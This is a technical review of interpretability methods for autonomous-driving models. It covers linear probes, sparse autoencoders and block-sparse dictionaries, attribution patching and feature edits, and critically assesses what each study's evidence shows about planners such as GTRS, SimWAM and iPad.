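A poor probe result does not prove that the information is missing from the model. Theodoridis and colleagues first averaged the activations over the whole image, which removed the information about which of a truck's indicators was on, and probes on the vision part of the models scored close to zero at identifying it. When they averaged the left and right regions separately, the score at 5 metres rose to about 85% for one model and 73% for another.

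### Probing for where other vehicles will be

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough use of probes on driving models. It compares three models based on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. One learned by imitating the recorded drivers (behaviour cloning), and another by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The third, SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. Jeon and colleagues trained the first two on increasing amounts of data, up to 80,000 scenes for behaviour cloning and 10,000 for reinforcement learning.

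The models scored better on ordinary measures when trained with more data. In unseen scenes, the largest behaviour-cloning model covered 81% of the distance to its goal on average and hit another vehicle in 7.3% of cases. The reinforcement-learning model covered 99% and hit another vehicle in 2.3% of cases. Jeon and colleagues asked whether such gains came from better prediction of other vehicles or from simple rules that usually work.

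They divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid, with cells 12.5 metres wide, and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy in one, two, three or four seconds. They scored the probes by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every cell equal weight, however rarely vehicles enter it. For the behaviour-cloning model, the score stayed below 10%. At 80,000 scenes, probes trained on its activations scored 6.1 percentage points higher than probes trained on the raw inputs for predictions one second ahead, but only 1.6 points higher at four seconds. The reinforcement-learning model did better overall, but by 10,000 scenes its four-second probe was slightly worse than one trained on the raw inputs.

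Probes for the car's own future position scored above 50% in the behaviour-cloning model. The activations therefore contain much more readable information about the model's own plan than about what others will do. More data helped the models give less weight to distant vehicles, but among nearby vehicles, probe scores were not clearly higher for those coming closer than for those moving away.

Jeon and colleagues then examined simulated runs that ended in a collision. For each grid cell, they compared the probe's probability shortly before the crash with its average over whole runs, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 counts as +50%. In the behaviour-cloning model, the signal was weak and spread out at 40, 30 and 20 steps before the collision, and concentrated near the car only in the last 10 steps, or one second at ten steps a second. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes hard, at 8 m/s², will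 still be going about 21 km/h after one second. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, though with far fewer collisions to analyse.

A late signal before a collision would be useful to an investigator because it suggests that the model registered the danger late, rather than registering it early and failing to brake. It is weaker evidence of how the models usually behave. Runs with an early signal may have ended without a crash, so looking only at collisions would over-represent late signals. Comparing the collisions with near misses, where the car avoided the other vehicle, would help to settle this.

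Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. When the models drove entirely alone, they left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an emptier road should be easier to drive. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the models rely spuriously on the presence of traffic, probably because the training data contain few empty roads. The effect shrank with more training data. The result is worrying, but a black-box tester could have found it just as well.

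### Editing a predicted position

The experiment closest to white-box testing changed what the activations indicated about another vehicle. In an early layer, each vehicle has its own list of 128 numbers, g. The probe for grid cell l at future time s has a weight vector w of the same length. To move the vehicle's predicted position to cell l, Jeon and colleagues added the average of these weight vectors over the S future times, multiplied by a strength α:

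g′ = g + (α/S) Σₛ wₗˢ

They then ran the rest of the network and used a second probe, in a later layer, to read the car's own plan. In some scenes they placed another vehicle's predicted position in the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved. They labelled 100 scenes for each model and left out unsuitable ones, such as those without other vehicles.

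| Model | Plan changed after adding a conflict | Plan changed after correcting a prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

Success rates varied widely around these averages. In the behaviour-cloning model, 20 of 23 attempts to change the route succeeded, but only 4 of 15 attempts to make the car speed up did. In the reinforcement-learning model, 11 of 16 attempts to make the car speed up succeeded. Some corrections also backfired. In two SMART examples, Jeon and colleagues corrected the prediction for another vehicle, and the car's own plan then turned the wrong way.

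The results support the view that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan, since nothing else in the scene changed. The strength of that influence is harder to judge, because any large edit can disturb the output. A useful baseline would be how often the plan changes after an edit towards a random cell. Jeon and colleagues show a few such edits, including one that left the plan unchanged and one that turned it into a zigzag, but they do not give a rate to compare with the 61% to 64%.

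The outcome they counted was also a change in a probe's reading. They did not let the car drive on with the edited activations to check whether it avoided a collision. The probe's 12.5-metre cells are also coarse. A lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so a complete lane change may leave the plan in the same cell, while a small movement across a cell boundary can count as a change.

The findings don't transfer directly to camera-based driving, because all three models receive the state of other vehicles and a map as numbers and never have to find a cyclist in a dark image. The inputs listed for the first two include goal coordinates for the other vehicles, which no real car would have, although these may be their current positions, mislabelled. Because of limits in the simulator, Jeon and colleagues also had to exclude scenes with traffic lights from the training data for these two models, so their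 study can't show whether probes would explain a decision at a red light.

### When a readable quantity goes unused

Theodoridis and colleagues found cases where a probe could recover the right answer from a model's activations while the model answered wrongly. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, found a similar gap when they asked models for the speed of the car carrying the camera. Probes recovered the speed with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, but the models' written answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. A tester with only the probe results would have overrated these models.

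A probe can also read information long before the planner can use the activations that contain it. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) examined a vision-language-action model at successive depths, numbered from 0 to 32. In merging and traffic-sign scenes, a probe identified the navigation command with 95% to 98% accuracy at depth 1. When the planner received the activations from each depth, half of the total reduction in its path error came only by around depth 15, and the error was lowest at the final depth. Probe accuracy was uninformative in emergency-braking scenes because the command hardly varied, so a probe could score well by always giving the same answer.

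To check whether the models used the information the probes read, Theodoridis and colleagues added or subtracted a probe's direction while a model described an image. In their examples, a person disappeared from the description or one traffic barrel became two, while the rest of the description stayed largely accurate. The probe directions for which way a pedestrian or bicycle was moving had no such effect, as expected from those probes' poor results. Jeon and colleagues' edits are the same kind of evidence, so they count for more than the probe scores alone.

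A probe combined with such an edit is clearly better than a heat map for inspecting a particular decision. The tester can check whether the activations encoded the other car's position correctly, and whether a different position would have changed the plan. But the tester has to decide what to probe for first and have labels for it. Probes for the positions of other vehicles did not directly reveal that the models relied on traffic to stay on the road. Probing would also miss an unexpected cue, such as a shadow or a roadside advertisement, if there were no probe for it. Sparse autoencoders extract features before anyone has decided what to look for.

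## Splitting activations into named features with sparse autoencoders

Engineers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations recorded from one layer of the driving network, without changing the network itself. The encoder turns these activations into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Each feature has a direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

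### Encoder, selection and decoder

For a list of activations x, the version in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of vision-language-action models, computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

a = z with all but its K largest values set to 0

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each W is a matrix of weights, and each b is a list of constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. With 2,048 features and K = 64, as in that study, each list of activations uses at most about 3% of the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over many lists of activations. Some versions replace the top-K step with a penalty on the sum of the feature values.

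For example, suppose the dictionary for the earlier two-neuron layer has found the right three directions: (1, 0) for a red light, (0, 1) for a wet road and (0.71, 0.71) for a parked van. Suppose also that the encoder uses these directions as its weights, all constants are zero, and K = 1.

| Scene | Activations | Values for light, wet road, van | Feature kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
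| Red light, damp road | (1, 0.2) | 1, 0.2, 0.85 | Red light | (1, 0) | 0.04 |
| Parked van | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7, 0.7, 0.99 | Van | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 |
| Red light, wet road | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.41 | Van | (1, 1) | 0 |

The usual measure of reconstruction is the explained variance, which is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their average. Here it is 1 − 0.04/0.387, or 90%. But the dictionary wrongly encodes one of the two red lights as a van, in a scene that it reconstructs perfectly. Training would not correct this, since the loss for that scene is already zero.

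Some features, called dead features, are never among the top K, so they take up space in the dictionary without describing anything. Motzkus and Bernhard add a loss term that rewards higher values for inactive features before the top-K step, to give them a chance of being selected again. In the twelve dictionaries they trained for the planner GTRS, the share of dead features still ranged from 0 to 24%. Having no dead features does not make a dictionary useful, since one such dictionary explained only 1% of the variance.

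### Nested dictionaries and blocks

The size of the dictionary affects how specific its features are. A small dictionary may have a single feature for vehicles, while a large one may have separate features for vans, lorries and parked cars but none for vehicles in general. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. For example, it may train the first 128 features to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, while also training the first 384 to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. General features therefore tend to come first and specific ones later.

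An archetypal autoencoder requires each direction in its dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one in the relaxed version. This is meant to keep the dictionary near what the network has encountered and make it more stable across training runs. Motzkus and Bernhard found that this variant did much worse on GTRS. They suspect that it memorised particular recordings, because their data contain many similar frames from the same drive.

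Both variants still assume that a concept is a single direction, which can only become stronger or weaker. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several. The encoder selects whole blocks by the length of their coefficient vectors and leaves the coefficients inside each selected block free. If a block of two directions has coefficients (3, 4) in one scene and (5, 0) in another, the length is 5 both times, so the concept is equally present. The difference between the two vectors could represent the kind of vehicle or the camera's viewing angle.

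Fel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data made by adding known shapes such as circles and spheres. Single blocks reconstructed the shapes with an explained variance of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a top-K autoencoder, which split each shape among many features. In an image classifier, one block covered curves of every orientation, whereas an ordinary autoencoder needed a separate feature for each small range of angles. This seems useful for driving, where the same car appears at many distances and angles, although the artificial data matched the assumptions behind the blocks.

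### How a feature gets its name

The features in a trained dictionary have no labels. The usual way to name one is to run many scenes through the network, sort them by the feature's value and look at the top ten or so. If they all show a car close ahead, "car ahead" is a reasonable first guess. Motzkus and Bernhard also group features that tend to be active together, so they don't have to label each one separately. They found several features for a car in front that differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

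The scenes that activate a feature most strongly are a biased sample of what it responds to. A feature that responds most strongly to red traffic lights may also respond, more weakly, to brake lights, which a tester would miss by looking only at the ten strongest scenes. Including scenes from the middle of the range would help. A feature can also look more general than it is if the scenes come from the same drive. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) therefore separated memorised features, which are tied to particular episodes or objects, from features that recur across many episodes in *Beyond Task Success*, a study of robot arms.

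Relevance maps for a single feature can provide more evidence, but Motzkus and Bernhard list several ways they mislead. A feature may stand for lighting or weather, which has no particular place in the image, or respond to the car's own speed. The map may also highlight everything except the object the feature depends on. They consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear name. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work on vision models for the view that a feature's name needs support from controlled interventions as well as from the examples that activate it most strongly. For a driving network, a tester could remove the car from the image and check that the "car ahead" feature's activation drops.

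### Control vectors in trajectory prediction

*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) is an early application of sparse autoencoders to driving, but it does not use named features. Taş and Wagner studied three networks that forecast the paths of road users from their past motion, a map and the state of traffic lights. They wanted a control vector, a direction that changes a forecast predictably when added to the activations, and they built one for speed.

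1. They collected activations for slow and for fast road users.
2. The autoencoder's encoder turned both groups into feature values, and they subtracted the slow values from the fast ones.
3. Principal component analysis, which finds the main direction in a cloud of points, reduced these differences to one direction.
4. The decoder turned that direction back into a list of 128 numbers, the size of the network's own activations.
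5. During forecasting, they multiplied the list by a setting τ and added it to the activations.

A setting of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%, and other settings within ±50 behaved similarly. The fit to a straight line had an R² of 0.984, compared with 0.969 for a control vector made without the autoencoder. The improvement is small because the plain method was already almost linear. The best autoencoder had only 128 features for 128 neurons, so it can hardly have separated many features that shared neurons.

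Taş and Wagner then tested the vector on artificially slowed traffic. They took the first half of each recorded future path and stretched it over the full time, which halved the speeds. The best of one network's six forecasts was off by 3.27 m on average. Applying the vector with τ = −50 reduced the error to 1.17 m and the share of missed paths from 58% to 24%. This required no retraining, but they knew in advance how much the traffic had slowed.

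Such a vector may represent more than the concept it is named after. The speed vector lay only 7.8 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector and 9.5 degrees from the acceleration vector. The overlap with "vehicle" makes sense because vehicles move faster than pedestrians, but it means that adding "speed" also adds nearly the same amount of "vehicle". Without the autoencoder, the angles were slightly larger, at 10.9 and 11.5 degrees, so the autoencoder did not help separate these concepts. In one example, raising a vehicle's speed before a right turn also changed its route.

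The method also depends on the training data. For a network trained on a second dataset, a probe classified speed with 75% accuracy instead of 95%, and the fit of the plain control vector to a straight line dropped from 0.969 to 0.275.

### Seven dictionaries for three driving world models

The networks in *Words in Motion* take lists of positions as input. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three driving world models that take camera images instead. Besides DriveLaW, they studied DriveWAM, which processes video and actions in shared layers, and SimWAM, which plans from a single current camera frame. They recorded activations at three layers of each model and trained seven types of dictionary on each of the nine layers.

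Three of the types were autoencoders with 4,096 single features: a plain top-K version that allows negative values, a Matryoshka version and a relaxed archetypal one. The other four had 1,024 blocks of up to four directions. Two of these, the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, come from Fel and colleagues. Tao and colleagues designed the other two, spatialBSF and a variant with blocks of different sizes. In spatialBSF, a block selected in one cell of the image grid can also contribute to the neighbouring cells, which suits large objects such as roads. SpatialBSF then measures its reconstruction error, corrects its coefficients and selects blocks a second time.

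To find out whether the features correspond to anything on the road, they needed labels. They produced a scene graph for each of 300 camera frames from 50 drives in four cities, that is, a list of the lanes, vehicles and traffic lights with the relations between them, such as "car A is ahead of car B". For each type of object they then searched 232 frames for the feature or block that best marked its position, and scored that choice on 66 frames from other drives. The score is F1, computed from pixels:

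F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + falsely marked + missed)

If a car covers 100 pixels and a block marks 200, of which 50 are on the car, F1 = 100 / (100 + 150 + 50) = 0.33. The table gives averages over the nine layers for dictionaries trained on all 68,538 scenes. The third column shows how well each dictionary reproduced the change in activations over about half a second.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Explained variance of changes over time | Mean F1 for cars, large vehicles, roads and lights |
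|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top-K | 68% | 44% | 0.24 |
| Matryoshka | 67% | 43% | 0.34 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 64% | 40% | 0.21 |
| Vanilla blocks | 75% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 74% | 56% | 0.33 |
| spatialBSF | 75% | 56% | 0.35 |
| spatialBSF, mixed block sizes | 75% | 55% | 0.34 |

Even the best dictionaries leave a quarter of the variance unexplained and miss over two fifths of what changes from one decision to the next. Fel and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. They coarsened the activations of DINOv3, a general vision network, until it did worse on practical tasks. The network still recognised and outlined objects almost as well at an explained variance of about 0.8, but it needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy in estimating distance. Other networks may tolerate more or less error, and dictionary errors may do different damage than coarsening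 does. Only the dictionaries for DriveLaW came near or above 0.8, and those for SimWAM explained 52% to 67% of the variance. The unexplained part is also a problem for certification, because nobody has inspected it.

The Matryoshka dictionary reconstructed the activations slightly less well than the plain one but located objects much better. The block dictionaries did well on both measures, but they had the advantage of more coefficients, since selecting 64 blocks allows 256 and selecting 64 single features allows only 64.

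F1 scores also varied widely between objects around the mean of 0.35. With spatialBSF trained on a smaller set of 800 scenes, the score was 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for trucks and buses, and 0.05 for traffic lights. The coarse grid accounts for part of the low score for lights. SimWAM divides the image into 12 × 21 cells, and the whole of a marked cell counts as marked. If a distant light fills a tenth of a cell, a block that marks exactly the right cell scores only 0.18. The test set also had only ten frames with traffic lights. Still, these dictionaries would be little help to a tester looking for the feature behind a stop at a red light.

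All the features together carried more information. Tao and colleagues averaged the whole reconstruction over each object's area and trained linear probes on the result. With the same smaller training set, the probes identified which of two cars was further left with 95% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two answers) and which was ahead with 84%. They distinguished red from green lights with only 66%, where guessing gives 50%, and that figure was measured on 17 lights, five of them red. The reconstructions therefore preserve a good deal of information about the scene, but reading it this way requires probes trained on labels, which the dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary.

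The benchmark also lacks pedestrians and road signs. Mapping rules and other neural networks produced the labels, and Tao and colleagues scored the dictionaries against these labels before any human correction. They scored each object only in frames that contained it, so the score does not penalize a block for marking cars on an empty road.

### Edits that avoided a collision

Tao and colleagues then changed the blocks and observed the planned path in two scenes where SimWAM's plan led to a simulated collision that was the car's fault. In the first, where the car would have hit a box truck, they added a direction within block 460 of layer 15, the block that best located cars. The car then approached more slowly and avoided the truck. In the second, they removed block 952 of layer 7, which responded to roads, and the car slowed down and passed a delivery truck with more room. Both edits also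 worked with two new sets of random noise in the planner, and the edited plans passed the checks on road, direction, comfort and time to collision.

The first edit was 10.3 times the size of the layer's original activations, and the second was 2.5 times. Removing one block can change the activations by more than their size because the contributions of different blocks partly cancel. For example, if one block contributes 2.5 and the others together contribute −1.5, the total is 1, and removing the first block leaves −1.5. Edits this large very likely produce an unrealistic internal state.

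The way Tao and colleagues found the edits weakens the evidence further. They used the scene labels to shortlist blocks, then tried different strengths, directions, image regions and combinations, and kept what removed the collision. They fitted the direction in block 460 on another scene, but they fitted it to slow the car without moving it sideways, so it is not very surprising that the car slowed. Both collisions also came from the data used to train the dictionaries, and they tested the edits only in NAVSIM's simple simulation, where other traffic does not react.

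Some of the controls support the edits. Three random directions within block 460 failed to prevent the collision, and restoring the original activations made the collision happen again. However, the chosen direction also prevented the collision when applied outside the region of the truck, so the effect can't depend on correcting the network's representation at the truck's position. For block 952, one of three random rotations also prevented the collision.

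The evidence for what the two blocks represent is better. In 122 other scenes, block 460 was more active when vehicles covered more of the car's lane (its correlation with lane clearance was −0.69), and block 952 was more active when the lane was clearer (0.64). These correlations weakened to −0.30 and 0.45 after Tao and colleagues controlled for differences between drives and for the image areas of roads and vehicles.

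A wider search covered 16 collision cases, eight in SimWAM and eight in a version of DriveLaW. Eleven of the selected edits prevented the collision in all three runs, but only six also passed every driving check each time. In several DriveLaW cases, the edited car avoided the other vehicle but broke another rule. The edits are best understood as showing that these blocks can influence the plan. Showing that a block does so through the concept it is named after would require applying a fixed edit of moderate size to new scenes.

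### Doubts about the dictionaries, and replies

Research on language models raises doubts that probably also apply to driving. One is that an autoencoder may reconstruct activations well but miss many of the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the top-K type recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

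The 71% figure lies in the middle of the range that Tao and colleagues report, so we can tell little from their reconstruction scores about whether the dictionaries found the right features. The bias towards common features is also worrying because a child running into the road is rare in driving data. The comparison is not exact, because the artificial network packed 32 features into each neuron, which makes the task hard, and nobody knows the true ratio in a driving network. When all features were equally common, the top-K type recovered 99.9% of them, while another type found 3 of the 3,200.

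Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary dictionaries for language models with partly random ones, in which the feature directions either stayed at random values throughout training or could move only a limited way from a random start. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. The result for edits matters most to testers, who would like to treat a successful edit as proof that a feature is real. However, the partly random dictionaries still learned a great deal in their remaining parts, so the scores may reflect weak benchmarks more than meaningless features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the current measures are insufficient, and they cite several studies in which autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks.

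Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of the features, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). The randomisation test exposed the same problem in heat maps. The remedy in both cases is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the driving network and discount whatever appears there too.

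The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights, or seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features that differed only in seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The top-K type, which did best in the artificial test, depended more on the seed than the older type with a penalty. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

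Gerasimov and colleagues partly answer this. They trained 96 top-K dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were eight times smaller. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the activations in each run, though each dictionary seemed to describe that region with different axes. This fits the argument for blocks, since a block describes a region without depending on particular axes.

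This is fairly reassuring for language models, where the unstable features mostly responded to things like punctuation and fragments of words. It is less reassuring for driving, because the unstable features were also rarer, and a small average effect can hide a large effect in a few dangerous scenes. Training several dictionaries and relying on features that recur is a sensible precaution. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such features with almost no loss in reconstruction. Tao and colleagues trained all their dictionaries with a single seed, so it is unknown whether blocks 460 and 952 would reappear with another.

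## Tracing and editing the features behind a chosen trajectory

Testing a driving decision requires knowing whether a named feature affected the choice of path. Two studies from 2026 come closest to such a test. Both add sparse autoencoders to trajectory-scoring planners and then change individual features. In July, Motzkus and Bernhard traced features to the separate scores that GTRS gives each candidate path, and switched off three features that seemed harmful. In October, Gagvani and colleagues edited the camera images given to SMTS, recorded which features responded, and strengthened features by hand to see whether the car braked.

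### Estimating a feature's influence

The exact method is activation patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain for language models. The tester runs the network on two matched inputs, such as a junction with a green light and the same junction with a red one. The tester then copies one activation from the red-light run into the green-light run and measures the change in the output:

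effect of e = |L(green scene, with e set to its red-light value) − L(green scene)|

Here L is the output of interest, such as the planned speed. If the tester has no matched scene, they can replace the activation with its average over many scenes, as Motzkus and Bernhard do.

Every feature needs its own rerun, which becomes expensive with many features and scenes. Researchers therefore often begin with attribution patching, a quick estimate based on slopes. For feature i and scoring head h, it is

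αₕᵢ = ∂fₕ/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

where zᵢ is the feature's value, z̄ᵢ is its average, and the derivative measures how fast the head's score changes when the feature changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. Motzkus and Bernhard average the absolute value of α over the scenes and give the result the sign of the average α.

The estimate is exact if the score is linear in the feature, but it can be badly wrong if the score is curved. Suppose a traffic-light score equals 1/(1 + e^(−3z)), where the feature z is 2 in one scene and 0.2 on average. In that scene the score is 0.998 and its slope is only 0.0074, so the estimated effect is 0.0074 × 1.8 = 0.013. Replacing the feature with its average lowers the score to 0.646, so the true effect is 0.35, about 26 times the estimate.

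*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this failure, in which a slope taken where the output is flat underestimates the effect. The paper notes that averaging slopes along the path between the two inputs reduces the error. Rule-compliance scores are especially prone to this error because they are usually close to their maximum, as the traffic-light score is in any scene without a traffic light.

The quick method can also overestimate effects. On a small language model, Syed and colleagues found that its estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects and only weakly related to them (R² = 0.27). Even so, it recovered known circuits better overall than ACDC, a slower method that tests connections by activation patching. Syed and colleagues recommend using the quick method first, then ACDC on the connections that remain.

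Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a way to tell in advance which estimates to distrust. They trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, not at the patched activation itself, and define a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|estimate|)

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. If R is much smaller than 1, the estimate is probably good. If it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. In the traffic-light example R is 2.7, a clear warning. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only from 0.013 to 0.049, so for a large change like this one the tester would have to split the correction into smaller steps or simply rerun the network.

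### From estimates to a circuit

Motzkus and Bernhard combine the quick and the exact method in four steps.

1. Attribution patching ranks all the features for each scoring head.
2. If the final circuit is to contain q features, activation patching measures the exact influence of the top 2q.
3. Pruning keeps the connection between feature i and head h only if its influence, divided by the largest influence on that head, exceeds a threshold τ.
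4. A Gini coefficient describes how specific each feature is, from 0 if it influences all heads equally to 1 if it influences only one.

Suppose τ = 0.25 and the largest influence on a head is 0.20. A feature with an influence of 0.06 stays in the circuit because 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, which is above τ, and a feature with an influence of 0.03 drops out. In the fourth step, a feature whose influence is split 10%, 10% and 80% among three heads has a coefficient of 0.7.

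A feature that attribution patching wrongly ranks low never reaches the exact test, so this procedure is most likely to miss features for the saturated heads. The threshold is also relative, so every head keeps at least its strongest feature, however weak that feature's influence is. A diagram in which all heads have connections is therefore weak evidence without the sizes of those connections.

The resulting circuit is also very short. It connects features just before the scoring heads to those heads, and leaves out how the network computed the features from the image. But because so little of the network comes after the features, there is less room for the kind of error that Zhang and Wang describe.

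Motzkus and Bernhard recognise the difficulty with compliance scores, which is that a high score means the planner found no evidence of a violation, so the scenes worth inspecting have the lowest scores. They suggest that future planners score violations directly, so that a strong activation would correspond to something the tester can look for in the image.

### The car ahead and the traffic light

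*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GTRS, which won a public challenge based on version 2 of the NAVSIM score. In the winning design, a generator proposes 100 paths for the current scene, and a scorer rates them together with 8,192 fixed paths. Motzkus and Bernhard placed their dictionary directly before the scoring heads, where each candidate path has its own activations. The same scene therefore produces different feature values for different paths, so a tester can ask why the planner preferred one path to another.

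In one example, the car follows another vehicle straight on where it could also turn left. Several features that respond to a vehicle ahead are active. Feature 162, which responds to yellow road markings at left turns, is also active, but it lowers the score of the chosen path, presumably because that path goes straight. A tester who looked only at the most active features would have missed that feature 162 counted against the decision.

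Motzkus and Bernhard then took the group of features that respond to a close lead vehicle and traced their influence on every head, using the ten scenes that activated each feature most strongly. The features influenced every head. Most of these connections make sense, since a vehicle ahead limits progress and the car must avoid hitting it. When they repeated the analysis with candidate paths that would probably hit the lead vehicle, the features influenced the two collision-related heads much more strongly.

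Feature 58, one of the "car ahead" features, also influences the traffic-light head's score, which is more worrying. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that GTRS learned a correlation, because a vehicle close in front often means that a junction or traffic light is near. The planner may therefore score compliance with the light partly by whether another car is ahead.

This is probably the best example so far of what white-box testing could add. It suggests testing scenes with a red light and an empty road ahead, and scenes with a green light and a stationary car. With the red light and empty road, GTRS would lack one of its usual cues and might rate a path through the light too highly. A black-box tester could think of the same scenes but would have less reason to try them first.

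Motzkus and Bernhard did not run these scenes, and their measurements do not show how much the correlation matters. Their version of activation patching uses the absolute change in the score, so the tester cannot tell from it whether the lead car raises or lowers the traffic-light score. It also measures one path at a time. If feature 58 lowers the traffic-light score by the same amount for every candidate path, the planner still picks the same one. The tester would need to know how often patching the feature changes which path the planner picks.

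The feature's name is also uncertain. It is based on the scenes that activate the feature most, and if cars do tend to queue at lights, many of those scenes probably contain a light. Feature 58 may then respond partly to the light itself, which would make its connection to the traffic-light head reasonable. Testing the feature on an image edited to remove the car but keep the light would help to decide this.

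### The camera that iPad ignores

In the iPad planner, Motzkus and Bernhard removed individual inputs to see which features changed. Removing the rear camera image changed none of them. They also found no measurable gradient from the output back to the rear image, so small changes to that image have no effect either.

The planner's design may explain this. According to *iPad*, the planner takes four images (front, front-left, front-right and rear). It computes where the car's four corners would be along each candidate path, projects those positions into the camera views, and reads the images only around the resulting points. It skips any view that contains none of them. Since the candidate paths normally lead forwards, few if any points can fall in the rear image.

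Motzkus and Bernhard propose either dropping the rear camera or adding something to the training that forces the planner to use it. If the planner neglects the camera because of its design, more training alone would achieve little, and engineers would have to change where the planner looks. The benchmark gives them little incentive to fix this, because the scoring rules in *NAVSIM* ignore some collisions that are not the car's fault, presumably including being hit from behind.

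This finding is useful because a planner that cannot detect traffic behind it might pull out in front of a faster car. A black-box tester could have found the same thing by blanking the rear image and noticing that the plan stayed the same, but only for the scenes tested. The network's design explains why the result should hold in nearly all scenes, though this explanation comes from reading the network's description and doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

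### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard improved GTRS's driving without retraining it by setting three features to zero in every scene. The circuit analysis had shown that one of them, feature 177, had a negative influence on several scoring heads. The other two, features 59 and 71, were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads. Motzkus and Bernhard scored the paths GTRS chose after the edit by the benchmark's rules instead of the planner's own predictions.

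| Score | Dictionary unchanged | Three features off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-model score, version 2 | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

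Inserting the dictionary lowered the score from 0.524 for the original GTRS to 0.496, but the edited planner still beat the original by 0.069. Setting the features to zero is a fairly mild intervention. Only 64 of the 256 features in the chosen dictionary are active for any one path, so zero is a normal value for most of them.

It is much less clear whether these three features are special. The score depends heavily on the dictionary, even with nothing removed from it. The table lists the five ordinary top-K dictionaries that Motzkus and Bernhard trained for GTRS.

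| Features | Active at once | Variance explained | Driver-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.134, which is more than the gain from switching off the three features. Doubling the number of active features in the largest dictionary added 0.042. With all its features intact, that dictionary also scored 0.028 higher than the original planner. It is hard to see why an imperfect copy of the activations should improve driving, unless its small errors happened to lead to better paths.

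If errors of 1% or 2% in the activations can shift the score this far, switching off almost any three features might do the same. The natural control is to switch off three randomly chosen features repeatedly and count how often the score rises by at least 0.096. *REINS* (2026), a study of when language models refuse requests, includes a control of this kind, setting the same number of randomly chosen features to zero. Motzkus and Bernhard report no such control, so the size of the gain is weak evidence that their circuit analysis picked out the right features.

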